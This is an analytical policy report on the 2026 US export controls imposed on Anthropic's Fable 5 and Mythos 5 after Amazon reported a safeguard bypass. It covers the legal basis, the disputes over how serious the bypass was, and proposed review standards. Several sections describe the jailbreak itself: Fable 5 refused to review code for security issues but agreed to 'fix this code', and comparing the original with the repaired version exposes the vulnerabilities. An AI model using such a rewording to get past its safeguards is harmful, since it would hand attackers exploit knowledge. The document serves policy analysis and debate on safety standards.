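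Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence uses by parties from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including allies, and didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

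A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a company to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 Commerce explained that merely being able to access technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The case for a deemed export is much stronger when Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

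Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay points out that an expert can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make distributing a program a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model a release either.

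The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit a jailbreak better, since the danger lies in particular answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled items that an answer could help develop.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, as CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

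Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor way to get a flaw fixed. The FDA can tell a manufacturer what its application lacks, and the European Commission has to evaluate a model before asking for mitigation. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but published accounts of it mention no flaw to fix and no test that a fix would have to pass. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter which criteria would lead him to lift the requirement and who would decide. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to remedy the problem.

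The jailbreak doesn't easily explain the order's scope. Amazon had got past safeguards on Fable 5, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, and repairing Fable 5's filters would not have made Mythos 5 safer. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

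Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a similar impression when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). The jailbreak probably explains why the government acted that Friday, and the government's existing worries about who could use Mythos help explain why it chose export controls and applied them to both models.

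### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic said the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Officials judged the bypass mainly by the danger of the model behind the safeguards. Fable 5 used the same model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had spent months warning that such a model could do great damage in the wrong hands. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he wouldn't take the model down over a known vulnerability. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were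 not national security threats because they did not surpass the standard Mythos had set.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced. In the demonstration the company saw, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and none of the narrower findings disclosed to Anthropic had led to a harmful result. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. If Anthropic was right, the bypass would rate zero on its draft severity scale.

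Anthropic's argument holds for the flaws found in the demonstration. If GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws on request, an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into finding them. But the trick still worked, and a demonstration on easy targets shows only the least it can do. The officials' fear would be justified if the same request also got Fable 5 to find serious, unknown vulnerabilities that weaker models miss.

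Testers could have checked how serious the bypass was by using the technique on Fable 5 to look for increasingly hard-to-find flaws in code, and comparing the results with those from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the hardest code, the safeguard had failed in the way officials feared. If it did no better than GPT-5.5, or its classifiers intervened, the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claimed. Neither the company's statement of 12 June nor Politico's account of the calls mentions such a comparison.

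Accounts of what Amazon found also vary widely. Fox Business reports that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while Axios' sources say it gave access to "portions" of them. Anthropic saw a few minor vulnerabilities. Nobody published evidence for the strongest claim that week. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to one outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report.

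Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online with restrictions, for example by temporarily blocking all requests to review code while both sides tested the technique. This would have inconvenienced programmers but let everyone else keep using the model. Politico's account of the calls doesn't mention anyone proposing it.

### What the two sides still dispute

The most damaging charge against Anthropic is that it refused to fix the flaw. Sacks made it publicly on 13 June, writing that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. The charge carries some weight because Sacks made it under his own name, but he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and he didn't claim to have been on the calls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and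 that the first call contained only a request to pull the model within 90 minutes.

Both sides' accounts are consistent with Amodei refusing to withdraw the model immediately. The evidence that he refused to repair it is much weaker. He did call the bypass minor, and officials could reasonably have taken that to mean he didn't intend to hurry. However, 90 minutes isn't normally enough time for a developer to train a new classifier and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests, so if the deadline was real, a demand to "fix or withdraw" was in practice a demand to withdraw.

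The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had, partly because one counts the hours of talks and the other counts the deadline. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had acted after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only the 90-minute deadline "with no details on the actual threat". If that deadline began at 1 pm, it expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. The company could have received a short ultimatum and still had several hours of talks. An official also told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, which contradicts the Anthropic side's claim that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon.

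Anthropic may have learned of the flaw before it learned of the government's concern. If Amazon reported the jailbreak promptly, Anthropic could have had the details by Thursday, but it would not have known that this was the threat officials meant. On Friday evening, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive, and that the government itself had provided only verbal evidence.

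Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, the restricted model. Albergotti doesn't identify the group, explain how it got in, or say that it used Amazon's bypass or Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion would fit the letter's warning about foreign military intelligence, but as Reuters described it, that warning was about a risk, not something that had already happened.

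It is also unclear who checked Amazon's finding. A White House official told Politico that the government had consulted the NSA about it and that the government felt it had "proof". Nobody has confirmed this on the record or described what the NSA did in the one night and morning it had. The NSA has the expertise to assess such a finding, but if it was already pressing for export controls, it wasn't impartial.

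CAISI's role is less clear. When a committee member asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the model, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He added that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, but he did not say that CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said that is-informed letters don't require one. The government may still have consulted individual agencies, but no formal procedure required it to obtain their technical judgement.

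### Amazon as investor, host, customer and finder

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and supplied much of its computing power. It also sold access to Anthropic's models and was one of the first companies to use Mythos.

These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. As an investor, it stood to lose money from anything that hurt Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public. It therefore had little obvious reason to exaggerate. As a host, it might share the blame if someone used Fable 5 through its cloud to attack a hospital. It also had many government customers and good reason to be frank with officials. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. It didn't confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the models (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity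 weaknesses*).

It is unknown whether Jassy wanted the models shut down. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. If so, he was raising an industry-wide problem, and the government responded with an order against one company. But he almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms.

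Amazon seems to have followed the letter of coordinated disclosure, since it told Anthropic privately and didn't publish the technique. The custom doesn't forbid privately warning a government, and members of Congress had criticised Intel for not warning the government about Meltdown and Spectre.

But Jassy spoke to Bessent no more than two days after Fable 5's launch, which left Anthropic very little time to check the report and prepare a fix. Two days can be enough to repair a hosted product, as OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in one day, but it is a short time to settle a disagreement about how serious a flaw is. Amazon took its warning to officials who could act before that disagreement was settled.

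Jassy's choice of official also mattered. He warned a Cabinet member who had great influence but no laboratory to test the claim. A coordinator such as CERT/CC has technical staff, though it can't order a product off the market. Amazon could have sent Anthropic and CAISI the same written report, specified which abilities the bypass had and hadn't unlocked, and asked CAISI to test the bypass within a few days. If Amazon believed an attack was imminent, it had good reason to go directly to a Cabinet member, but none of the published accounts attributes that belief to Amazon.

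## The dispute over the required standard and the models' return, June and July 2026

Anthropic's staff flew to Washington on 14 June, but their first day of talks with the administration ended without a resolution (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company restore Mythos 5 to what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because the government had approved each recipient.

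Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic's dates show that the export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, the figure given in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, and De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) uses that count. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised them only that it would move as quickly as possible. Press accounts of the shutdown's length range from two weeks to three.

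### The terms of the return

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had taken part in the talks, that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model. He wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither phrase describes a test that a model could pass or fail. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The word "approve" is surprising because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lifting the controls did not settle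 whether Commerce had the legal power to impose them.

Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. When a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, the company will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers available to help. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the repaired safeguards so that the government can test them independently. It also promised computing power for government research and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. None of these commitments lets the government block a launch or requires Anthropic to delay one until it has fixed a known flaw.

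The main technical change was the new classifier, which sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The evidence that it repaired the flaw is limited. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, and the company did not publish the number of attempts or the results for reworded versions.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about the safeguards in general and doesn't establish that CAISI retried Amazon's technique. It is also awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, there was less reason to take the model offline. CAISI's own view would be more useful than Anthropic's summary, but De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June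 to stop publishing its model assessments.

### The government's case

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before anyone had measured the extent of the bypass. Anthropic had told them how dangerous a Mythos-class model could be, and Amazon, one of its investors, had reported a way past the safeguards. Sacks emphasised that the warning came from a partner that both the company and the government trusted. If the warning was right, waiting might let attackers use the bypass against banks or hospitals, whereas acting on a wrong warning would temporarily deprive the public of a product that had been on sale for three days.

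Zvi Mowshowitz opposed the order in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, but he also gave the best reply to people who called the bypass harmless. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry about the open cage. On this view, the bypass was a concern even though Amazon's researchers had found only minor vulnerabilities.

Sacks also presented the government's demand as modest. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He called the demand "a reasonable safety request" in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), and said Anthropic's reaction was at odds with its reputation for safety. He denied that the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon played any part. Fortune (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides and also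 described a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, which supports Sacks's account of what officials asked for.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 before the government had set up the review process in the June executive order. The Decoder notes that the company didn't wait for a planned clearinghouse that could have approved the release. Anthropic describes that clearinghouse as a body for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the separate process for examining models wasn't due until 1 August. Waiting for that process would have delayed the launch by more than seven weeks for a voluntary review. Axios reports that Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to deploy the model, which would answer the complaint if officials confirmed it. Even so, the company could have asked for a written agreement on what would happen if someone found a jailbreak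 after the launch.

One official also complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The same is true of every developer with a public model, so the complaint is persuasive only if Fable 5 was so dangerous that the usual risk was unacceptable. Some in the administration apparently believed it was. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, to make sure that the national security apparatus was "hardened enough". That would be a good reason for a short delay, since agencies could use the time to repair their own systems. But Anthropic could not have met this condition by improving a classifier, and nobody said when the government would be ready.

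### How Anthropic could call the flaw minor

The Algorithmic Bridge asked why a company known for its concern about safety didn't simply fix the supposed jailbreak. The Decoder recalled that Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". Three years later, he was defending a model that someone had just jailbroken.

The two positions are compatible. The danger Anthropic had described was the underlying model's ability to find serious vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks. A bypass that doesn't give users access to this ability is minor, however dangerous the model is. Anthropic says Amazon's technique gave access only to the probably harmless material that Anthropic's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

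One of Amazon's results fits that description poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 once produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and it later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should stop. Anthropic responds that all eight other models it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that attackers gained nothing from that piece of code. But it doesn't answer the bear argument, because a task that Haiku can do is too easy to show how much of Fable 5's ability the bypass unlocked.

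Mowshowitz proposed a harder test, in which someone would use Fable 5 and Amazon's technique to look for a vulnerability in real, unpatched software without knowing where it was. The vulnerability would be one that Mythos had exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account describes only tests on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

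Anthropic's caution also made its position harder to explain. It published the detailed list of what Fable 5 should and shouldn't refuse only after the model had returned. So on 12 June, an official who heard that Amazon had got past the safeguards had little way to tell whether Anthropic considered a blocked request dangerous or had blocked it as a precaution.

### What Moussouris found in Amazon's report

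Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who helped write the two international standards on handling software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. She published her analysis on 15 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Fable 5 did so, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

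An attacker could use the same method. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that Fable 5 has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so someone who submits another company's code can compare the original with the repaired version to see where the hole was. The scripts could also help an attacker. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned that Fable 5 could write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a vulnerability. A script that checks whether a patch works may do much the same thing, so Moussouris and the people who spoke to Axios may have been describing the same output.

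Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Programmers need to ask a model to repair a file, explain the repair and test it, and the wording of the request doesn't show whether they own the code. She compared the order with a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The change was meant to restrict intrusion software but was so broad that it also covered the vulnerability reports that security teams send each other. She later helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work.

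She was less consistent about whether the technique was a bypass. In her analysis she wrote that asking a model to fix bugs and test the patches "is not a guardrail bypass". But she told TechCrunch that the method in Amazon's paper was "a guardrail bypass technique", according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. She added that other models often needed no bypass because they wouldn't refuse the direct request. The second description is more accurate. Fable 5 refused one request and accepted another that revealed much the same information, so the safeguard did fail, even if it was protecting something of little value to an attacker.

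Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, which is a reason for some caution, but Mowshowitz had seen nobody claim that she misdescribed it. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't bear on whether her analysis was correct.

The repair partly bore out her prediction. Anthropic blocked the technique, but only by more often refusing harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government wouldn't single them out. Neither she nor Anthropic has published how many more requests the new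 classifier refuses.

### The security specialists' letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Over 40 people had signed it by that evening and more than 100 eventually did, including security staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. According to SC Media, their main argument was that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They wrote that the bypass only allowed people to review code for security flaws, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi could do as well. They also wanted future rules to come from an open democratic process that drew on independent research.

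The number of signatures is evidence of what security professionals think of such controls, but not of what Amazon found, because Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read the paper. The letter's claim that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at attacking is also in tension with its claim that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". If attackers can adequately substitute GPT-5.5, it should be a fairly adequate substitute for defenders too.

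In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos offered a way to reconcile these claims. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. If he was right, defenders lost most when the order took away Mythos 5, which vetted companies were using to find holes in their own systems. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards did not justify taking Mythos 5 from them. The government's separate worries about who had access to Mythos might have justified it, but cutting off only the suspect organisations would have harmed defenders much less.

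### Four possible standards

The argument over Amazon's report was also about how safe a model must be before a developer may sell it. The table compares four answers.

| Standard | Who favoured it | Did Fable 5 meet it on 12 June? |
|---|---|---|
| No known jailbreak | The White House, according to Wired | No |
| No universal jailbreak | Implied by Anthropic's objection to a recall over a narrow one | Yes, as far as anyone had reported |
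| No marginal risk over models already on sale | The letter's signatories; also the first test in Anthropic's draft severity scale | Yes on Amazon's examples; unknown on harder ones |
| Layered defence with a fast response | Anthropic | It had the layers; the two sides dispute its response |

A ban on known jailbreaks is attractive because officials can apply it without judging severity. For an extremely dangerous model, even a small gap in its safeguards may be unacceptable. But Anthropic warned in its statement of 12 June, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". UK AISI's test results support this. The rule would also reward developers for looking less hard, since they would then know of fewer jailbreaks. And any partner or rival could get a product withdrawn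 with one clever prompt.

Sacks's public demand was narrower, that Anthropic patch the jailbreak Amazon had reported. A developer can meet that demand, and Anthropic says it did, but someone else may find a different wording that gets around the patch.

A ban on universal jailbreaks targets the techniques that would help attackers most. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time it returned. But the ban means little unless it specifies how much expert effort a model must withstand. A narrow jailbreak can also be disastrous if it exposes one critical vulnerability in widely used software, and Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating in such a case. Whether Amazon's technique is narrow is also debatable, because it unlocks only one kind of help but anyone can try it on any code they can copy.

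Marginal risk is the best measure of the harm that a jailbreak adds. If anyone can download Kimi and get the same answer, blocking that answer in Fable 5 protects very little. The government reasoned similarly when an official said that other companies' models were no threat because they fell short of Mythos. But the official compared the whole underlying model with its rivals, while Anthropic compared only what Amazon had got out of Fable 5.

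Marginal risk is a problematic standard because so much depends on one judgement. Amazon's three-word prompt has been public since Moussouris's article, so it would get the maximum score for discoverability on Anthropic's draft scale, but it would still rate zero overall if Anthropic judged that it added nothing to existing tools. The standard also lets the least careful company set the level for everyone. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Once one developer has released a model with a dangerous ability, its competitors can truthfully claim that theirs add little.

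Layered defence with a fast response best fits what developers can achieve, because it assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits the harm they do. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But Anthropic itself confirms the severity, and it has set no deadline for responding to less severe jailbreaks.

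The developer considered the flaw described in Amazon's report minor, so under its own rules it would have had no particular reason to hurry. It had a new classifier by 30 June, but the model was offline for most of that time, so nobody can know how long the fix would have taken had the model stayed online. A regulator could make this standard much stronger by requiring a temporary measure, even a crude one, by a set deadline and by having someone outside the company rate the flaw's severity.

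### Acting first and giving reasons afterwards

None of these standards settles what officials should do in the first hours, when nobody knows how bad a flaw is. Mowshowitz thinks the White House needs the power to demand that a developer take a model like Fable 5 offline when the government has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He even thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. Afterward, he argues, people must examine the government's claims, and he found that these did not hold up given Moussouris's account. Anthropic took a similar position in principle, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

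This division is sensible. A shutdown of a day or two does little harm compared with a serious attack, and testers can learn a good deal in that time. The case for deferring to the government weakens as the days pass, because it has had time to test its claim. By the third week, the public still had no evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Under an emergency power that lapsed after a few days unless officials published their reasons, or showed them to a court if they were secret, the government would have had to justify the shutdown or end it much sooner.

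The order also shut out people who could have helped with the testing. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked the administration to exempt British citizens and companies, and it refused. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical". Mowshowitz notes that the restriction threatened to cut off UK AISI, which had tested Fable 5 before its launch and was well placed to judge the bypass and the repair.

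### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. On 26 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would comply and release GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview before making it more widely available. But OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The restricted stage lasted about two weeks.

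OpenAI agreed to a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic had received. But the request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that argued. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had predicted to Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". De Mooy likewise suspects developers decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

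The two companies appear to have faced different standards. Fable 5 came off the market over one reported bypass, although nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. UK AISI had found several universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, though OpenAI mitigated them. Under either of the first two standards in the table, GPT-5.6 had the weaker record. Capability doesn't obviously explain the difference either. In mid-June an official had said that no other company's model surpassed the level set by Mythos, yet the White House restricted GPT-5.6. The new model may have reached that level, or officials may have lowered the threshold, but they published no score from which outsiders could tell which.

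As a procedure, the staged release was much better than the order against Anthropic. No customer lost a tool already in use, and a small group of known organisations could look for problems before the public had access. But De Mooy points out that the government never defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She says roughly 100 organisations had approved access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A small security firm or university laboratory that wanted to test the model could not apply on known terms. Neither Gold nor Ghaffary and Eastland mention any flaw that OpenAI had to fix, or any test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, before the wider release.

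## Government review and company decisions to hold back models, August to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages without published rules for the government's part in the process. The June executive order had called for a review framework by 1 August, which was supposed to provide such rules. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

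### The unpublished framework

Officials have confirmed little more. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that companies would meet at the White House the next day but gave no details of the framework. Under the executive order, the review is voluntary and can last up to 30 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, writes that the tests assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

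Most other details come from leaks. Three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) say the White House would show the framework only to the companies involved. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said it covers the most advanced American models and exempts those with published weights. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that it was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it probably changed little for companies that CAISI was already testing.

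The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and companies did not have to publish their results or say whether they took part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for the framework's publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

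As far as is publicly known, the framework doesn't cover repairing flaws. A test of hacking ability helps in judging severity because it shows how dangerous a model could be if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't show how easily they fail or whether a repair has worked. Such a test also wouldn't have settled the June dispute over how much of Fable 5's known hacking ability Amazon's technique had unlocked.

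The exemption for open models is also questionable. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. The exemption has some justification. Open models don't yet match the best American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, and Chinese developers probably wouldn't volunteer for an American review. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, comes close to the leading American models in some areas. If open models are exempt because they are weaker, the exemption should end when one catches up.

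Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a reliable safety test. The review mainly gives officials an early look at what models can do, including abilities useful for attacking or defending networks, and they would want to keep that private anyway. This is a good reason to classify test questions and results, but a much weaker one for hiding which models need a review or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the outcome.

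Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework is officially voluntary, but companies had seen in June what could happen to a developer that resisted. Industry figures also worried that firms outside the briefing wouldn't know enough to opt in. OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the framework to make reviews more consistent. It may do that for them, since they attended the briefing, but small developers that don't know what the tests involve can't prepare for them.

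### Michelle De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing advanced models before release is reasonable in principle. She objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion, and therefore on relationships and politics. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy proposes |
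|---|---|---|
| What makes a model subject to review? | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests | Unclassified categories of ability and a stated standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on when they start or whether officials can extend them | A maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
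| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it by August, with no published criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Nothing | Written reasons, a way to end the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

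Export-control rules are a precedent for the first proposal. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy warns against relying on a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can measure this in advance, but it can also stay just under the limit or improve a finished model with a little extra training. She would use such a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, along with tests for dangerous abilities and attention to the developer's release plans.

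None of the five questions is about who should repair a flaw. But De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined decisions, and officials could use one of these, permission to proceed with conditions, to require a repair. For example, they might allow a launch if the developer blocks a particular jailbreak technique and CAISI confirms the result. The developer would then know what it had to fix, which Anthropic apparently didn't know when it received Lutnick's letter.

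De Mooy's proposal to allow release when the 30 days run out protects developers from endless delay, but it could also reward a developer for waiting without fixing a serious flaw. She would let the government keep a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave reasons. This safeguard depends on the government having that authority, and lawyers doubted that export controls gave it the power it had used against Anthropic. Congress would probably have to create a clearer legal authority.

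De Mooy also expects the government could encourage participation by letting companies advertise that a model had completed the review. Customers might then take completion as proof of safety, though a model could complete a test of its hacking ability while every known jailbreak still worked on it.

### Gold Eagle and flaws in other people's software

The June executive order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq. Gold Eagle collects reports, checks whether the vulnerabilities are real and removes duplicates. It then sends the confirmed findings to software makers through CISA's existing coordinated disclosure system, which Carnegie Mellon University hosts. It also helps prioritize repairs and distribute patches. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure,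 such as power grids, take part voluntarily.

A clearinghouse makes sense because AI can find vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a security conference in August that organisations needed "ruthless prioritization". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. Legal protection for participants was also uncertain, because the main law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

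The Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles vulnerabilities that a model finds in someone else's software, which the software's maker can usually patch. It doesn't settle who repairs flaws in AI systems themselves. Its process might suit a bug in the code around a model, such as the two conventional vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It doesn't suit jailbreaks well, because the developer may deny that a jailbreak matters and there may be no patch to distribute. Participation is voluntary, so the clearinghouse can't make a developer act on a report.

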